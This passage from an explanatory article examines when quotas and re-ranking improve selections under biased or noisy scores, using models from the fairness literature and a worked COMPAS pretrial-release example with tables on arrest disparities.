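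| Group B's true top score | Ranking by observed score | Equal shares | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (scores accurate) | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.583 |
| 0.75 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| 1 (scores halved) | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

In the middle case, equal shares do slightly better than the uncorrected ranking, but giving group B 43% of the places does better still. In this example, equal shares beat the uncorrected ranking only when group B's true top score is above about 0.71.

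Celis and colleagues found a similar limit with real scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which about 385,000 students took. Women were a quarter of the students but would have received only about 10% of 10,000 places awarded by score. The researchers assumed that the exam understated women's ability and stretched the women's scores until the two averages matched. Under this assumption, requiring between 11% and 19.4% women raised the average true score of the people admitted, but requiring 25% lowered it. This is probably because men's scores were more spread out, so men were still more common among the top scorers after the averages were matched.

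### Noisier scores for one group

A score can be right on average for both groups but less precise for one. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) modeled this case in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*. They assumed that both groups have the same bell-shaped distribution of latent scores, and that each observed score is the latent score plus random noise, with more noise in one group.

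Ranking by observed score selects too many people from the group with noisier scores when fewer than half the candidates can get a place, because luck gives more of them very high scores, and too few when more than half can. Emelianov and colleagues proved that selecting both groups at the same rate selects better people on average than ranking by observed score, except when there are places for exactly half the candidates, where the two rules give the same result.

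A selector who knew how noisy the scores were could do better by moving each score towards the average:

best estimate = average + s² / (s² + e²) × (observed score − average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the latent scores and e is the standard deviation of the noise. If s and e are equal, a person who appears to be 2 points above average is probably only 1 point above it.

The table shows results for two groups of equal size when 10% of all people are selected. One group's scores have no noise, and the other's have as much noise as real variation. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average person.

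| Rule | Noisier group selected | Other group selected | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest observed scores | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.39 |
| Same rate for both groups | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Highest best estimates | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.53 |

Equal selection rates are therefore a good rule for a selector who doesn't know how noisy the scores are, but they lead to slightly worse selections for one who does. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) adds an exception. If candidates respond strategically to the selection rule and responding is harder for one group than the other, equal rates can produce a better selection than even a selector who knows the noise would make, because competition within each group becomes more even.

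Noise is a poor explanation for the racial gap in COMPAS scores. Extra noise in one group's scores would make that group over-represented at both ends of the scale, but Black defendants in Broward County are over-represented among the highest scores and under-represented among the lowest. The scores also rank people about equally well within each group.

### Quotas that miss a second attribute

A quota on one attribute can make representation worse on another. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) showed this in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*, using a model in which people have a visible attribute, colour, and a hidden one, shape. True quality doesn't depend on either, but selectors rate green people 0.5 standard deviations too high and star-shaped people 1.5 too low.

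Most green people in the example are stars, so green people as a whole get lower ratings despite their bonus. A selector who sees only colour would conclude that green people need a quota. The table shows the model's results when there are places for 20% of everyone. An unbiased selection would take 20% of every subgroup.

| Subgroup | Share of the pool | Selected without a quota | Selected with a colour quota |
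|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | 50% | 59% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 31% | 25% |
| Green stars | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Orange stars | 10% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota helps green circles, who already had the largest advantage, and hurts orange stars, who had the smallest chance. Average quality still rises slightly, from 1.18 to 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, because many green stars deserved a place. But if colour has no effect on the ratings and stars lose 3 standard deviations, the same quota lowers average quality from 0.97 to 0.88.

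Smirnov and colleagues tested the idea on several datasets, including the COMPAS raw scores. They report that a correction would make non-Black men, who are already under-represented among the highest scores, even less common there. This helps those men, because a high score makes release before trial less likely.

The description of the COMPAS test is inconsistent, because it names race as the visible attribute but then describes an adjustment for gender. The result makes sense only for gender, since a correction by race would put more non-Black men among the highest scores. The published version, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups* (2021), leaves the test out of its main text. The model is therefore better evidence for the effect than the COMPAS result.

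One remedy is to set a selection minimum for each combination of attributes. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for this when people belong to several groups that face bias. An agency can set these minimums only for attributes it records, and some combinations may contain very few people.

### Does re-ranking COMPAS correct a mistake?

To test whether a score understates a group, one can compare how people from different groups with the same score do later. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of nearly 25,000 American law students. Students of colour had much lower admission test scores than white students, but the gap in bar exam pass rates was too small to justify the gap in admission rates. This supports correcting a ranking based on those test scores.

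The same check gives a different result for COMPAS. Black and white defendants with the same decile score had similar rearrest rates, so by that measure the scores do not overstate Black defendants' risk. If rearrest is the right outcome to measure, re-ranking replaces lower-risk people with higher-risk ones, as in the example where group B's scores were accurate.

The earlier example of a benefit for everyone with a score of 1 shows how large the tradeoff might be. Matching the pool's racial makeup would move about 250 of the 1,085 places from white to Black defendants. Every Black defendant with a 1 already has a place, so the additional places would go to Black defendants with a 2.

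About 21% of white defendants with a score of 1 were rearrested. Among Black defendants, the rate was 23% for those with a 1 and about 39% for those with scores from 2 to 4. If the rate for Black defendants with a 2 was 30%, moving the 250 places to them from white defendants with a 1 would raise the number of people on the list who were later rearrested from about 235 to about 257, an increase of roughly a tenth.

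The answer changes if the police are more likely to arrest Black reoffenders than white ones. The table shows the share of these defendants who would have been rearrested if the police had treated them like white defendants, which is the assumed 30% divided by the size of the disparity.

| How much likelier a Black reoffender is to be arrested | Adjusted rate for Black defendants with a 2 | Effect of moving 250 places |
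|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | 22 more reoffenders |
| 1.2 times | 25% | 10 more |
| 1.43 times | 21% | no change |
| 2 times | 15% | 15 fewer |

The last column counts only the reoffenders whom the police would arrest at the rate for white defendants, so the real numbers are larger. The figures also depend on the assumed 30% and on ProPublica's uncorrected sample, in which rearrest rates are too high. This correction does not improve the selection when the disparity in arrests is small.

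The biased-score model assumes that the two groups reoffend equally often. With the corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, this also requires the police to be about 1.4 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one. The evidence suggests a disparity at least that large for drug offences but probably a smaller one for violence. A proportional quota is therefore easier to defend for a list based on the general score, which counts drug charges and misdemeanours, than for one based on the violent score.

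A quota may not select the right people even when the disparity is large. Equal shares worked in the uniform example because the bias did not change the order within group B. If the police patrol some Black neighbourhoods more heavily than others, residents of those neighbourhoods will have longer records and higher scores than equally risky Black defendants elsewhere. A quota by race would then give most of the extra places to people from lightly patrolled neighbourhoods, because it would not correct for the hidden attribute, neighbourhood.

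FA\*IR leaves its user to judge whether a correction improves the selection. The losses that Zehlike and colleagues report don't help with this, because losses in COMPAS scores would be the same whether the correction made the selection better or worse. Measuring losses this way is common in the field. The 2022 survey by Zehlike and colleagues gives, as its simplest measure of a list's quality, the sum of the observed scores of the people on it, and no reordering can raise that sum.

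An agency that uses FA\*IR therefore has to turn its view of the arrest data into a minimum share. In the example with 1,085 places, that means:

- **Rearrest is a fair measure for both groups.** The uncorrected list, which is 37% Black, has the lowest risk. Any higher share is a redistribution of places, and the agency needs a reason for it other than accuracy.
- **Arrests exaggerate the difference, but part of it is real.** The best share may be somewhere between 37% and the 60% in the pool, and a proportional quota may overshoot.
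- **Arrests account for the whole difference, and equally for everyone in the group.** A share of 60% is a correction, and it selects safer people.

A redistribution can still be justified. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that places can be reserved for reasons other than the quality of the people selected, and a county might decide that a benefit should reach Black and white defendants in proportion to their numbers. It should then consider what harm this does and to whom. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that if the victims of violent crime mostly live in the same communities as the offenders, a more lenient detention cutoff for Black defendants harms Black communities. This objection applies to decisions about detention and release, but has much less force for places in a treatment programme that makes reoffending less likely.
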